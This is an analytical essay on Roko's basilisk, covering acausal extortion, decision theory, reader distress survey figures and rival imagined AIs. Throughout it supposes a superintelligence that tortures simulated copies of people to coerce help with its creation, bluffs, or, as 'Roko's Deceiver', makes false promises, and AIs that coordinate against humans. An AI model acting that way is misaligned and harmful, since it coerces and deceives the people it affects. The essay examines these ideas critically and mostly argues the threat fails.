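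People can care about their copies without thinking that they are the same person. The newsletter Exolymph (2016) quotes an argument that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program would be at most like assault, because nothing irreplaceable is lost. In reply, the writer imagines ten conscious replicas of themselves and thinks it would obviously be wrong to kill five, since each is self-aware. This is a reason for people to protect copies as they would protect strangers, rather than as themselves. If a person weights a copy's suffering at w relative to their own, the expected loss from refusing is 100 × w for one copy, so helping is worthwhile only if w is above 0.1. With ten copies, the threshold falls to 0.01. Someone moved by concern for others would also have to consider everyone else whom an AI willing to torture copies might hurt.

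None of this reassures a person who may already be the copy. Dr. Evil has reason to fear the torture even if he doesn't believe that he and his duplicate are the same person, because if he is the duplicate, the Force will torture him.

Several commenters on Armstrong's post doubted that an AI could reconstruct Dave's mind from typed conversation, and one compared it to compressing a high-definition film into a few hundred bytes. An AI working from the records of someone long dead would have a similar problem. A defender of the threat can reply that a poor copy might still take itself for the original, because it cannot compare its memories with the original's life. But Elga's principle covers only states that a person could not tell apart, so it can't be used to calculate the chance of being a poor copy. Such a copy might also decide differently from the original, so the original's refusal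 would be a less reliable guide to what the copy does.

If simulations can't be conscious, the AI can't torture them, and anyone who is conscious can be sure they aren't simulated. Supporters of the simulation argument usually assume that any system with the right computational structure can have experiences, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. One of Armstrong's commenters proposed asking the AI how it makes pain out of algorithms and bytes. Nobody can yet answer that, or fully explain how neurons produce pain. The expected loss from refusing shrinks in proportion to the probability that simulated minds are conscious. If a person puts that probability at 10%, the expected loss falls from 100 to 10, which is no more than they would lose by helping. With L at a billion instead of a million, they would have to be more than 99.99% sure that simulations cannot feel for refusing to be the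 better choice.

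## What a human can commit to, and choosing not to think about the threat

The case for refusing assumes that a person can settle on a policy and keep to it, but people may feel differently about a threat after a bad night's sleep. People with no control over any AI can still either resolve to refuse or avoid modelling the punisher in enough detail for its policy to affect what they do.

Let a be the chance that a person helps if the AI really would punish refusal, and b the chance that they help if it really would not. As before, D is what the AI gains from their help and k is what it loses by punishing them. Compared with never punishing, a policy of punishing gains the AI

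(a − b) × D − (1 − a) × k

The earlier limit on yielding, k/(D + k), is the case where b is zero. With Bob's figures, D = 10 and k = 1, the results are these:

| Person | a | b | Gain from a policy of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, who can read Bob's code | 100% | 0% | +10 |
| Someone who always refuses | 0% | 0% | −1 |
| A frightened reader who cannot tell what Bob would do | 30% | 30% | −0.7 |
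| A frightened reader with some real insight into Bob | 30% | 20% | +0.3 |

Refusing keeps both a and b at zero. Not modelling the threatener makes a and b equal, whatever their size. The frightened reader with no insight loses 3 on average by helping, but Bob still does better by not punishing them, because they would have helped just as often without the threat. A little insight can make punishing worthwhile for Bob. When a is 30%, this happens once the gap between a and b exceeds 7 percentage points. For the superintelligence with D = 10,000 and k = 100, a gap of 0.7 points across the population would be enough.

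### Choosing not to model the punisher

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky recommended not thinking about the threat, arguing that a blackmailer could have a motive to follow through only if the target had modelled it in detail. An acausal blackmailer can't deliver its threat as an ordinary one does, so the target has to work it out, and a target who hasn't done so has in effect received no threat. Leaving an ordinary blackmail letter unopened is risky because the blackmailer may assume the target has read it, but an AI that could predict people in detail would know how little they had worked out.

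Deliberate ignorance only requires people to lack a detailed model of how a particular AI reasons, so it is still open to those who have heard Roko's argument and can't choose to forget it. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that even he knew enough to build such a model, so nearly everyone already lacks one and only has to avoid developing it.

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon (2023), a LessWrong moderator, offers people frightened by the basilisk a simple argument for leaving the subject alone. If acausal trade is dangerous to think about, people shouldn't think about it, and if it isn't, worrying is mostly a waste of time.

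This leaves out a possibility that the post itself lists, that the threat is real and people could do something practical about it. In that case, people who ignored the threat might miss a chance to escape it. But to find out which action would help, they would first have to build the dangerous model of the AI, working out what it wanted and whether it would keep its word.

Like refusal, ignorance does not protect people from an AI that punishes them regardless. An AI that mechanically punished everyone who had known of it would punish even people who had heard the story once and forgotten it, though it would gain nothing by doing so. As with refusal, ignoring the threat is still the better choice in the running example if fewer than 10% of capable punishers would behave like this.

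Some people fear that they have already thought too much about the threat. LessWrong user Horosphere wrote that they had never had the chance to avoid the idea while knowing it was dangerous. They first dismissed it using causal decision theory (CDT), then learned about functional decision theory (FDT), "at which point it made sense". They argued that someone in that position probably can't get out of it just by deciding to stop thinking about the idea.

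A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* who had thought about such threats for about ten months had a similar worry. By their own account, they had only considered some characteristics of an AI or an alien "in a kind of general way", which is far from knowing how either would decide. Stopping thinking about the threat is also useful at any stage, because insight that a person never acquires can't widen the gap between a and b.

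### How firmly people can resolve to refuse

An AI that could predict people's refusal without being told would also predict any weakness in their resolve. Someone who resolves to refuse but has a 2% chance each year of losing their nerve has about a 45% chance of giving in at some point over 30 years (1 − 0.98³⁰). For the superintelligence above, the highest safe chance was about 1%, which would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,000, and few people could honestly claim that about any resolution.

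This is less alarming than it looks, because the 1% limit assumes that people would never help without a real threat. If a frightening post makes someone lose their nerve, the lapse doesn't depend on what the AI would do, so it raises a and b equally and gives the AI no motive to carry out the threat. People's ignorance of what the AI would do therefore makes up for much of their unreliable resolve.

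A commenter on Raemon's post points out that understanding a decision theory, even very deeply, is different from implementing it. A person can accept every argument for FDT and still pay a blackmailer, or follow every step of Roko's argument without acting on it. When another LessWrong user told Horosphere that people can choose whether to act on such threats, Horosphere asked whether they always have that option, and a very frightened person may not feel that they do.

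A sincere resolution to ignore such threats is easy to make, but it rests on arguments, so every new objection gives the person a reason to reconsider. A habit of ignoring them holds up better because the person doesn't reopen the question each time. One participant in the discussion compared this habit to telling a small son that tantrums were not the way to get what he wanted. A parent with that habit doesn't work out during each tantrum whether giving in would be worth it.

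A habit of ignoring threats might also lead people to ignore ones they should take seriously. Raemon thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century and wants people to absorb that and then do whatever seems right. Raemon admits that newcomers probably find the arguments for AI catastrophe and for acausal extortion about equally bewildering. A sensible habit would therefore cover only threats that nobody has made and that reach a person only through their own speculation about what some agent might do.

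A binding device, such as a contract with a penalty for ever helping the punisher, is stronger in principle, but it works only if the penalty is larger than the loss the person expects to avoid by helping. In the running example, a person who expects to lose 100 by refusing and 10 by helping would pay a penalty of up to 90 to break the contract. If they came to think the AI was ten times more likely, they would pay up to 990. The contract would also have to distinguish helping the punisher from ordinary work on AI, and it would keep reminding them of a threat they are trying to ignore. For most people, the habit is probably the best choice.

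### Is a rough idea of the AI enough?

People can't reliably refuse a threat, but the same limits make them poor targets because they can't check whether the threat is real. Raemon argues that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI would require simulating it in high resolution, which might take a brain the size of a planet. A person who only vaguely imagines a future AI therefore can't make such a deal with it.

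But the same post also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that simulation is an inefficient way to reach acausal agreements and that distant civilizations could instead write short proofs about each other. The reader who had worried for ten months found this scarier, because reasoning about an AI seems easier than simulating one.

One of Critch's examples, Payor's lemma, makes clear what such a proof requires. Let x stand for "the agents cooperate", and let □ mean "it is provable that". The proof takes six lines:

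1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), which follows from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is an assumption about the agents.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 3 means that the agents will cooperate if they can prove that a proof of their cooperation would guarantee it. Programs that can read each other's code may be able to verify this, and the rest of the proof then follows without any simulation. A person can also write out the six lines, but cannot verify line 3, or any similar assumption about blackmail, for an AI that nobody has built. Short proofs reduce the computation a person needs, but the person still has to know how the AI decides.

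Horosphere argued the other side in *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, dated 26 April 2026 on LessWrong, and in a question thread a few months earlier. The post's main answer to Yudkowsky, as described above, is that people need to model only the part of the AI that decides whether to punish. Horosphere adds that if the AI could run through Roko's argument and then discard it, a person who found it sound must have been wrong. That is correct, but it doesn't help that person, who can't tell whether they are wrong.

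Participants in the question thread disagreed about how much anyone can predict about a superintelligence. One thought that people had almost no idea what it would want from them. Horosphere compared it to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can't predict its moves, but they can predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn. The other participant replied that people understand chess well and have seen a great many games, whereas nobody has a comparable understanding of acausal trade. This reply is the better argument, because the rules of chess explain why a queen is worth more, but there are no agreed rules for working out whether a superintelligence would carry out an acausal threat.

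Another participant repeated Yudkowsky's point that the AI would do best to bluff, and added that a person who had done nothing resembling mathematics could not detect the bluff. The participant recalled someone asking Nate Soares, co-author of the FDT paper, whether a superintelligence could make the chance of follow-through smaller than 1 in 10²⁴. Soares answered, "Flatly: yes."

Nobody should be that confident in an informal argument, but the running example only requires the chance of follow-through to be below 10%. Someone who is 95% sure that Soares is right meets this condition, even if punishment is certain when he is wrong. If L were a billion, they would have to be more than 99.99% sure.

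Horosphere also pointed out that LessWrong's users agree the threat fails but disagree about why, and that none of their arguments is decisive. This matters less if the arguments are independent. If five independent arguments each have a 50% chance of defeating the threat, it has only about a 3% chance of surviving all five. The actual arguments overlap, since several depend on how little people know about the AI, so the true figure would be higher.

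The post ends by asking readers to imagine that they had given the basilisk a 0.1% probability, ignored it, and turned out to be wrong. It concludes that a rational person who is already caught would try to speed up AI progress. With c at 10 and L at 1,000,000, a 0.1% chance of punishment makes helping worthwhile, because the expected loss from refusing is 1,000. But the post doesn't derive the 0.1% figure, which is ten times p in the running example, before allowing for the chance that the AI doesn't follow through. A commenter objected that extreme suffering shouldn't outweigh everything else unless it is also likely enough. People also have to consider what speeding up AI might do to everyone else.

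Horosphere wrote elsewhere that, because of the basilisk, they wouldn't contribute to AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) even if they could. They also suggested that the post itself could count as an attempt to appease the basilisk. So the idea has apparently influenced at least one person's intentions, but that person resembles the frightened reader with no insight, whose help gives the AI no reason to carry out the threat.

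LessWrong readers voted the post down to −8 points. Horosphere has since withdrawn many comments and wrote that they had "unshared" most of their submissions to the site.

People may not always be poor targets for acausal extortion. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, agreed in a comment on Raemon's post that such extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. But he worried that the argument from human limitations would no longer apply once advanced AIs exist. AIs might extort one another, and a person who asked a capable AI to analyse the threat could learn enough about it to become vulnerable.

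### How many people it frightens

Most of the evidence of distress is anecdotal. Raemon wrote in 2023 that roughly once a month LessWrong's moderators saw a new user worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other users would explain why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer would reply with a special case the explanation hadn't covered. This count includes only people who posted about their fear, and nobody checked how badly it affected them. Roko's regret and his colleague's nightmares are individual cases, and press reports of a terrified community mostly inferred the fear from the 2010 ban.

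The best numbers come from a volunteer survey of LessWrong's current and former readers, which ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports 3,083 respondents, about half of whom answered the questions about the basilisk. Of those who answered, 75 (5.1%) thought Roko's argument was correct, 339 (23.1%) accepted the argument but thought its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) rejected it. Eight people called the argument correct but said they didn't know what it was.

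The survey also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about it:

| Longest period of worry | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| An hour or less | 711 | 46.8% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week to three months | 19 | 1.3% |
| Nine months or longer | 6 | 0.4% |

Of the respondents who had worried about the basilisk, 88% did so for no more than an hour. The analysis gives the figure as 93.8%, but that includes people who had never worried. On a separate question, only about a fifth of respondents said they had ever felt anxiety about the basilisk, so many of the brief worries must have been mild.

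These figures are consistent with a few people being badly upset and a large majority being sceptical. They may understate the distress, because anyone who left the community to escape the subject was less likely to take the survey. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely to have worried, and autistic people were somewhat more likely.

Fear doesn't seem to have produced much help for anyone building AI. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But their donations came to about $6,600, roughly 5% of the total, which matches their share of the respondents. According to the analysis, one person lying about their donations could distort these results, and people capable of worrying about the basilisk may already have been the sort who gave money to reduce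 the risks of AI.

### Advice for people who are frightened

Raemon thinks that people who have been distressed for more than a week are often caught in a loop, in which thinking about the threat makes them anxious and the anxiety makes them think about it more. Another explanation rarely ends the loop, because they then wonder whether they understood the explanation properly. A commenter in *is acausal extortion possible*, a thread started by another worried user, advised people to check whether fear has affected their reasoning. Fear might, for instance, make worrying interpretations stand out or make people less rigorous where their feelings are involved.

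The suggestions in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* are mostly ordinary ones:

- Get enough sleep, food, exercise and company. Someone who finds exercise hard could start with a ten-minute walk.
- Find something else interesting to think about, so that the worry has time to fade.
- Ask a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations of limited length, preferably in person or by video, with the aim of being able to move on.
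- Talk to a therapist, or try a self-help book based on cognitive behavioural therapy if finding a therapist is too difficult.
- See a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. Raemon guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month.

One commenter correctly objected that changing how people feel doesn't settle whether the threat is real. But a person can't solve the open problems of decision theory by worrying about them, and can reasonably stop trying without having refuted every version of the argument. Another commenter added that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it.

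Raemon called these suggestions first guesses, and had not seen anyone go from really worried to not worried. But Raemon knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously, were not worried about extortion, and mostly got on with their daily lives.

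## Rival AIs that punish or outbid the punisher

Anyone who can imagine an AI that punishes people for not helping it can just as easily imagine a rival that punishes people for helping the first AI, which would make helping dangerous too. This rival is a counter-agent, an imagined AI whose existence or policy would defeat the punisher's threat. Other counter-agents compete with the punisher for human support by offering better terms. This answer only requires people to notice that the punisher is one possible AI among many, not to hold firm against its threat or stop thinking about it.

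The blog post *Thoughts on Roko's basilisk* (2020) objects that the definition of the punisher is arbitrary. It suggests an AI that punishes people in inverse proportion to the effort they put into creating it, one that tortures the families of everyone who did not invent it, and one that uses a slightly different method of torture. All three still punish people for doing too little, so none makes helping dangerous. But helping one gives no protection from the rest if each AI wants to exist instead of the others. In the running example, p = 0.0001 and L = 1,000,000, so a person who refuses loses 100 on average. If 20 equally likely AIs share that probability and each accepts only help meant for itself, helping one of them saves the person 5, which is less than the c = 10 they give up by helping. Helping stops being worthwhile once there are ten or more such AIs. The argument fails if all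 the AIs would accept the same help, such as work that speeds up AI in general.

An AI with the opposite policy undermines the threat more directly. In the LessWrong question thread that Horosphere started, the user Interstice imagined two AIs that hate each other, the second of which tortures anyone who helped the first. The second AI has a motive similar to the punisher's, because helping its rival makes its own existence less likely. Another participant asked why people who fear the punisher don't also fear an AI that tortures anyone who wasted time on such nonsense, or hope for one that rewards them for it with unlimited free ice cream.

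The opposing AI has the same credibility problem as the punisher, since it too would have to follow through after its threat had failed. But its targets would be easier to identify, because helping the punisher leaves records of donations or employment, while a decision not to help usually leaves none. It would also have far fewer people to punish, since hardly anyone has tried to help the punisher.

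### The many-gods objection

The same move is a standard reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence because a believer gains eternal happiness if God exists and loses only some worldly pleasures if not. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even someone who thinks God very unlikely should try to believe. Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's* makes the comparison with the basilisk in its title, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* notes that both bets "assume a vengeful Almighty".

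According to the many-gods objection, Pascal left out other gods who might exist, some of whom would punish people for worshipping the wrong one. Yudkowsky's version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) includes a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Since every god offers an infinite reward, it doesn't matter that some gods are more likely than others. Believing and not believing both have a chance of an infinite gain, so the wager gives no reason to prefer either.

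The basilisk's stakes in the running example are finite, so relative probabilities matter. A punisher ten times as likely as the AI opposing it is also ten times as dangerous. An opposing AI must therefore be likely enough, not just conceivable, to cancel the threat.

### How closely the threats must cancel

Let p_A be the probability of an AI that would punish people for refusing to help it, and p_B the probability of an AI that would punish them equally severely for helping the first. Someone who refuses loses p_A × L on average. Someone who helps loses c + p_B × L. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if

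(p_A − p_B) × L > c

With p_A = 0.0001, L = 1,000,000 and c = 10, the results are these:

| p_B | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from helping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Help |
| 0.00005 | 100 | 60 | Help |
| 0.00009 | 100 | 100 | Equally good |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 110 | Refuse |
| 0.0002 | 100 | 210 | Refuse |

Helping stops being worthwhile once p_B reaches 0.00009, which is 90% of p_A. The two threats don't have to cancel exactly, because helping requires a definite sacrifice and refusing doesn't. If the opposing AI would punish people ten times as severely, it could be a tenth as likely and have the same effect.

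The formula also works for someone who has no idea which AI is more likely. If they think p_A is as likely to exceed p_B by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount, the expected difference is zero and they should refuse. To justify helping, they would need a reason to think the punisher is more likely than its opponent.

With larger punishments, however, a much smaller reason is enough:

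| L | p_B needed to make refusing as good as helping, as a share of p_A |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 99.99999% |

When L is 100,000, refusing is as good as helping even if there is no opposing AI. When L is a billion, someone who thinks p_B is 1% below p_A should help, because helping saves them 1,000 on average and costs 10. Someone who thinks p_B is 1% above p_A has just as much reason to refuse. Nobody can estimate either probability to within a factor of ten, let alone 1%, so nobody can use this calculation to decide whether to help at these stakes.

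### Pascal's mugging

This sensitivity to tiny differences is part of a more general problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a very small probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs everything else. Bostrom presents it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. However little Pascal trusts him, some reward is large enough to make the bet look worthwhile, and Pascal finally hands over the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite", so Pascal can't reply that infinite values cancel.

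In Yudkowsky's earlier version, the mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the mugger's number has one more arrow. An agent that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities can't make this threat improbable enough to ignore, because a few extra symbols make the number vastly larger but add little complexity. Yudkowsky points out that unless the probabilities of opposite outcomes cancel exactly, the tiny difference that remains will determine everything such an agent does. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no satisfactory solution.

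The basilisk invites the same escalation, since people can always imagine a worse punishment. But the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* stresses that the term "Pascal's mugging" applies only to cases that combine very high stakes with a very small probability, and that people sometimes misapply it to any case with high stakes. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is not obviously small enough, since people insure against risks of that size and nobody calls that Pascal's mugging.

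How well the comparison holds therefore depends on the probability, and participants in the question thread gave very different estimates. Horosphere thought that responding to the basilisk almost certainly changed the probability of something significant happening by more than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps by more than 1 in 100. Another user listed five unlikely things that would all have to be true, including that the AI could reconstruct his brain and had nothing better to do with its resources, and estimated the probability at 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. With L at 1,000,000, Horosphere's lower figure gives an expected loss of 1,000, and the other user's gives 0.0001. The other user would have reason to help only if L were above 100 billion, and he would then be facing a Pascal's mugging.

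One proposed solution is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If nothing could be worse for a person than a loss of 1,000,000, the opposing AI would need to be only 90% as likely as the punisher, however horrible the torture. The limit can look arbitrary, though, and it implies that someone already facing the worst possible loss should not care if the torture becomes longer.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post also tried to cancel the mugger's threat. One asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely instead of less. Another answered that the mugger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The mugger's statement is weak evidence, especially given the obvious motive to lie, but it favours one outcome over its opposite. The punisher has made no such statement, so any evidence that it is more likely than the AI opposing it must come from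 reasoning about what future AIs will want.

### Is the punisher more likely than its opponent?

Horosphere thought there was such evidence. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, they rejected the comparison with Pascal because people may build a superintelligence on this planet within a few decades of thinking about the basilisk. That is a good reason to take future AIs more seriously than imaginary gods, but it raises p_B as well as p_A, since the opposing AI would also be a superintelligence built by people.

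Horosphere also argued that most AIs would want to exist, whatever their goals, since they could not achieve them otherwise. An AI with exactly the opposite goals to some other AI would be much rarer. If one AI wanted to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water, its exact opposite would be hard even to describe. However, an opposing punisher does not need opposite goals. Interstice's second AI has the same reason to want to exist as the first, and they are rivals because both want control of the same future. Another participant considered AIs that would regret having come into existence and might punish whoever built them. He accepted that there might be fewer of these, but thought they might care much more.

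The punisher's fame is another reason to think the probabilities are unequal. Horosphere called the punisher a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two people who forgot to agree on where to meet in a city might both go to the main railway station. Similarly, an AI looking for a threat that people of the past would have anticipated might choose the one they had all heard of. Interstice replied that what stands out to "largely clueless humans" has very little effect on which AI eventually exists. Horosphere agreed, but thought it could still affect what that AI chose to do.

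Horosphere is right that a threat can't influence people who have never thought of it, so a famous threat has a larger audience. But an AI that studied that audience would find that most of it had dismissed the threat, as had most people who answered the question in the 2016 LessWrong survey. People who have read enough about the basilisk to be worried have often come across the opposing AI too, since it is one of the usual replies. The punisher's fame gives some reason to think p_A is higher than p_B, but nobody can say whether the difference is 1% or 50%. In the running example, helping is worthwhile only if the difference is more than 10% of p_A.

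Horosphere then suggested that rivalry might not matter if a single AI came to dominate the world, since no other AI would be left to punish the people who had helped it. Interstice answered that the objection requires only that more than one outcome be possible, not that two AIs exist at once. This is correct, because p_A and p_B can be the probabilities of two different futures. A person deciding today doesn't know which AI will dominate and may help the one that loses.

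*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that the rivals might cooperate. It argues that agents able to compete acausally should also be able to reach acausal agreements, and would gain more from agreeing than from competing. Possible AIs without human values might agree to punish people who had not helped bring about a superintelligence, since each AI would gain some chance of existing. They could leave humans out of the agreement, much as people cooperate with one another while killing and eating animals. Such a coalition would raise p_A and lower p_B in the formula.

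Interstice saw no reason for these AIs to be natural allies, since they would probably differ as much from one another as from AIs with human values. AIs with roughly human values might even be the largest single group, because it would include every AI that people successfully gave the values they intended, while failed attempts could produce almost any values. Horosphere still expected the other AIs to outnumber that group and agree among themselves.

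A coalition would also make the follow-through problem worse. Suppose 20 possible AIs agree that whichever of them comes to exist will punish the refusers. The one that exists must supply all the resources for the punishment, and the other 19 can never give it anything in return. It has a reason to keep the agreement only if it follows the policy it would have chosen before knowing which of them would exist. The coalition also gains much less from human help than a single AI would. If people's efforts mainly decide which AI arrives first, one member's success is usually another's loss.

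### Why paying one threatener may attract others

So far p_B has been a fixed number, but it may depend on how people respond to the punisher. Interstice compared people who give in to the English kings who paid a tribute called Danegeld to Viking raiders, who took the money and came back for more. If people help the AIs that are most willing to threaten them, other AIs have a motive to threaten those same people. An AI that would lose out if people helped the punisher has little reason to plan punishments for helpers when nobody helps, but it has more reason once many people do. Horosphere conceded this, but still thought that a simple punisher was more likely than an AI that tortures people for obeying one.

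Suppose 100 possible AIs each threaten a person with the same loss at the same probability, and each demands help that would require the person to give up 10 units. Each demand is worth meeting on its own, since it avoids an expected loss of 100 units. Meeting all of them means giving up 1,000 units. If the AIs make these threats only because the person gives in, a person with a policy of refusing would have lost nothing. And if some of the demands conflict, as with Interstice's two AIs, nobody could meet them all.

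Counter-agents are therefore more useful to someone who already has a policy of refusing than to someone still comparing probabilities. The policy doesn't help against an AI that would punish refusers regardless, and it assumes that the other AIs can predict who gives in. But Roko's argument already requires the punisher to predict this, so a believer in the basilisk can't easily object to the assumption.

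### Judge, Discounter, Benefactor and Deceiver

Some counter-agents would win people over instead of frightening them. A LessWrong commenter argued that possible AIs must compete for the human support that would bring them into existence, and that punishment alone is a poor way to compete. The commenter proposed a series of AIs, each making people a better offer than the last.

Like the punisher, Roko's Judge demands everything a person can give and punishes those who refuse. But it also promises its supporters a wonderful outcome, so people should prefer it to the punisher. Roko's Discounter makes the same promise and threat but asks for much less, perhaps a single payment of $1,000 or $0.01, or any effort at all. The commenter compares this to choosing the cheaper of two equally good laundry detergents. Roko's Benefactor offers the same reward, asks for equally little and punishes nobody,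 which should appeal to people who would rather live in a world with less suffering.

Someone replied that AIs in a bidding war could promise anything, since they would not have to keep their promises. On this view, the winner would be Roko's Deceiver, which would charge people as much as they could afford, promise bigger rewards to those who paid more, and swear them to secrecy so that nobody else resented the arrangement.

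| AI | Demand | Reward for supporters | Penalty for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Everything a person can give | None | Terrible |
| Judge | Everything a person can give | Wonderful | Terrible |
| Discounter | As little as $0.01 | Wonderful | Terrible |
| Benefactor | As little as $0.01 | Wonderful | None |
| Deceiver | As much as each person can afford | Whatever attracts support, but it may never pay | Not specified |

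The reply also pointed out that an AI can ask for too little. If 8 billion people each gave $0.01, the total would be $80 million, which would not pay for one large AI data centre. If 1% of them gave $1,000, it would be $80 billion. An AI that really depended on these payments would therefore charge whatever price raised the most money, which might be high.

### Would people switch to the better offer?

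The commenter assumes that an AI's chance of existing depends entirely on the support it attracts, and concludes that the Benefactor's strategy is dominant. In game theory, a choice is dominant if it is best whatever others do. But under the commenter's assumption, each person's best choice depends heavily on what others choose.

Suppose the reward is worth 1,000,000 to a person, the penalty costs 1,000,000, full support costs 10 and a token contribution costs 0.01. If everyone backs the same AI, it is certain to exist, and the results are these:

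| AI that everyone backs | Each supporter gets | One person who refuses gets |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | −10 | −1,000,000 |
| Judge | +999,990 | −1,000,000 |
| Discounter | +999,999.99 | −1,000,000 |
| Benefactor | +999,999.99 | 0 |

All four outcomes are stable, because nobody gains by switching alone. If everyone else backs the punisher, a person who switches to the Judge gets the punisher's penalty and no reward, since the Judge will never exist. Someone who took the last step, from the Discounter to the Benefactor, alone would lose 1,000,000, although the commenter says that this step needs no coordination or sacrifice.

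People who could choose together would not choose the punisher, since they would get 0 each if they backed no AI, which is better than −10. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that nobody would be under pressure to help an extorting AI unless people had first coordinated on building only AIs that extort them, which they have no reason to do. Today, nobody faces a world in which everyone else already backs the punisher.

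### Does the bidding defeat the threat?

When no AI has much support yet, a person can compare the offers by their probabilities. Suppose the punisher and the Benefactor each have a probability of 0.0001 and the person can back only one. Backing neither means an average loss of 100. Backing the punisher reduces this to 10. Backing the Benefactor doesn't reduce the loss of 100 but adds an expected reward of 100, so the person loses only 0.01 overall. The Benefactor wins narrowly, and would lose if its probability fell below about 0.00009. That is almost exactly the figure for an opposing punisher, because a reward that people give up by helping the punisher discourages them as much as an equal penalty for helping it. The bidding argument therefore also depends on a difference between probabilities that nobody can estimate.

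The comparison is less favourable to the Benefactor if torture is worse than the best possible reward is good, as many people would say. If the reward were worth only 100,000, the Benefactor would have to be nine times as likely as the punisher. And a person who could support both AIs would have no reason to choose between them. Giving up 10.01 in total would avoid the penalty and keep the chance of a reward, so the Benefactor would not draw help away from the punisher.

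The offers also have to be credible. Once an AI exists, rewarding past supporters can't bring it into existence any sooner, so a causal decision theorist would neither pay the reward nor carry out the punishment. Keeping promises may be even less attractive than carrying out threats, because a Benefactor that everybody supports has to reward them all, while a punisher that everybody obeys has nobody to punish. An AI kind enough to want to reward its supporters might well be kind to everyone, including people who had contributed nothing, in which case nobody would need to contribute even $0.01.

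People would also need to tell the AIs apart. Someone who gives money to an AI company today can't direct it to a Benefactor, and speeding up AI might benefit any of the five. A Deceiver could look exactly like a Benefactor until it was too late. With a probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 1,000,000, paying 10 is worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of keeping its word. Paying 0.01 is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.01%, so a low price makes honesty matter less, which also helps the Deceiver. But the Deceiver's more elaborate schemes make little sense here, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't set different fees for different people or swear anyone to secrecy, and people know only the terms they have imagined for it.

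Finally, the AIs must need human support. Interstice thought that any one person's influence over which AI comes to exist was probably negligible, and companies have commercial reasons to build AI whether or not anyone fears or hopes for a particular superintelligence. If support makes no difference, the AIs have nothing to bid for, and the punisher has no reason to threaten people.

The bidding argument therefore doesn't refute the punisher's threat, because it adds more imagined AIs whose promises are about as hard to believe. But believing the threat and not the promises is hard to justify. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would spend resources torturing people who refused to help it, because that policy once made it more likely to exist, should also think a superintelligence might reward its supporters for the same reason. If they wouldn't send $0.01 to a Benefactor because nobody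 can show that it would reward them, they have the same reason not to help the punisher.

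## Building a different AI, or one that protects against the punisher

Neither the punisher nor any of its imagined rivals will exist unless somebody builds it. Yudkowsky made this argument in a Reddit comment that *Roko's basilisk* quotes. He put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero. If he had ever expected this of a particular design, he wrote, "then I would just build a different AI instead".

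The article doesn't date the comment, which probably comes from the Reddit discussion of the xkcd comic in November 2014. A reader of *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, had just seen Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate somewhere around that discussion. Roko had asked for the same remedy in 2010, when he wanted to replace coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the existing plan needed replacing.

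### A choice that many people share

Yudkowsky spoke as though one person would decide what to build, but the decision may depend on many people who can't consult each other. Suppose 1,000 people know about the punisher, and it will exist only if at least 100 of them help. As before, helping costs 10, and a punisher that exists makes each refuser lose 1,000,000. Each person's result depends on how many of the others help:

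| Others who help | This person helps | This person refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 or fewer | −10 | 0 | Refuse |
| 100 or more | −10 | −1,000,000 | Help |

Two outcomes are stable, one where nobody helps and one where all 1,000 people do. In the first, a person who starts helping loses 10 and gains nothing. In the second, a person who stops helping loses 1,000,000. An outcome with exactly 100 helpers would not last, because any one of them could stop, save 10 and prevent the punisher from existing.

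Everyone prefers the outcome in which nobody helps, and people are already close to it, because few accept Roko's argument. But a person who expects others to help out of fear may have reason to help first. With these numbers, helping is the better choice if the chance that 100 others will help is above 1 in 100,000.

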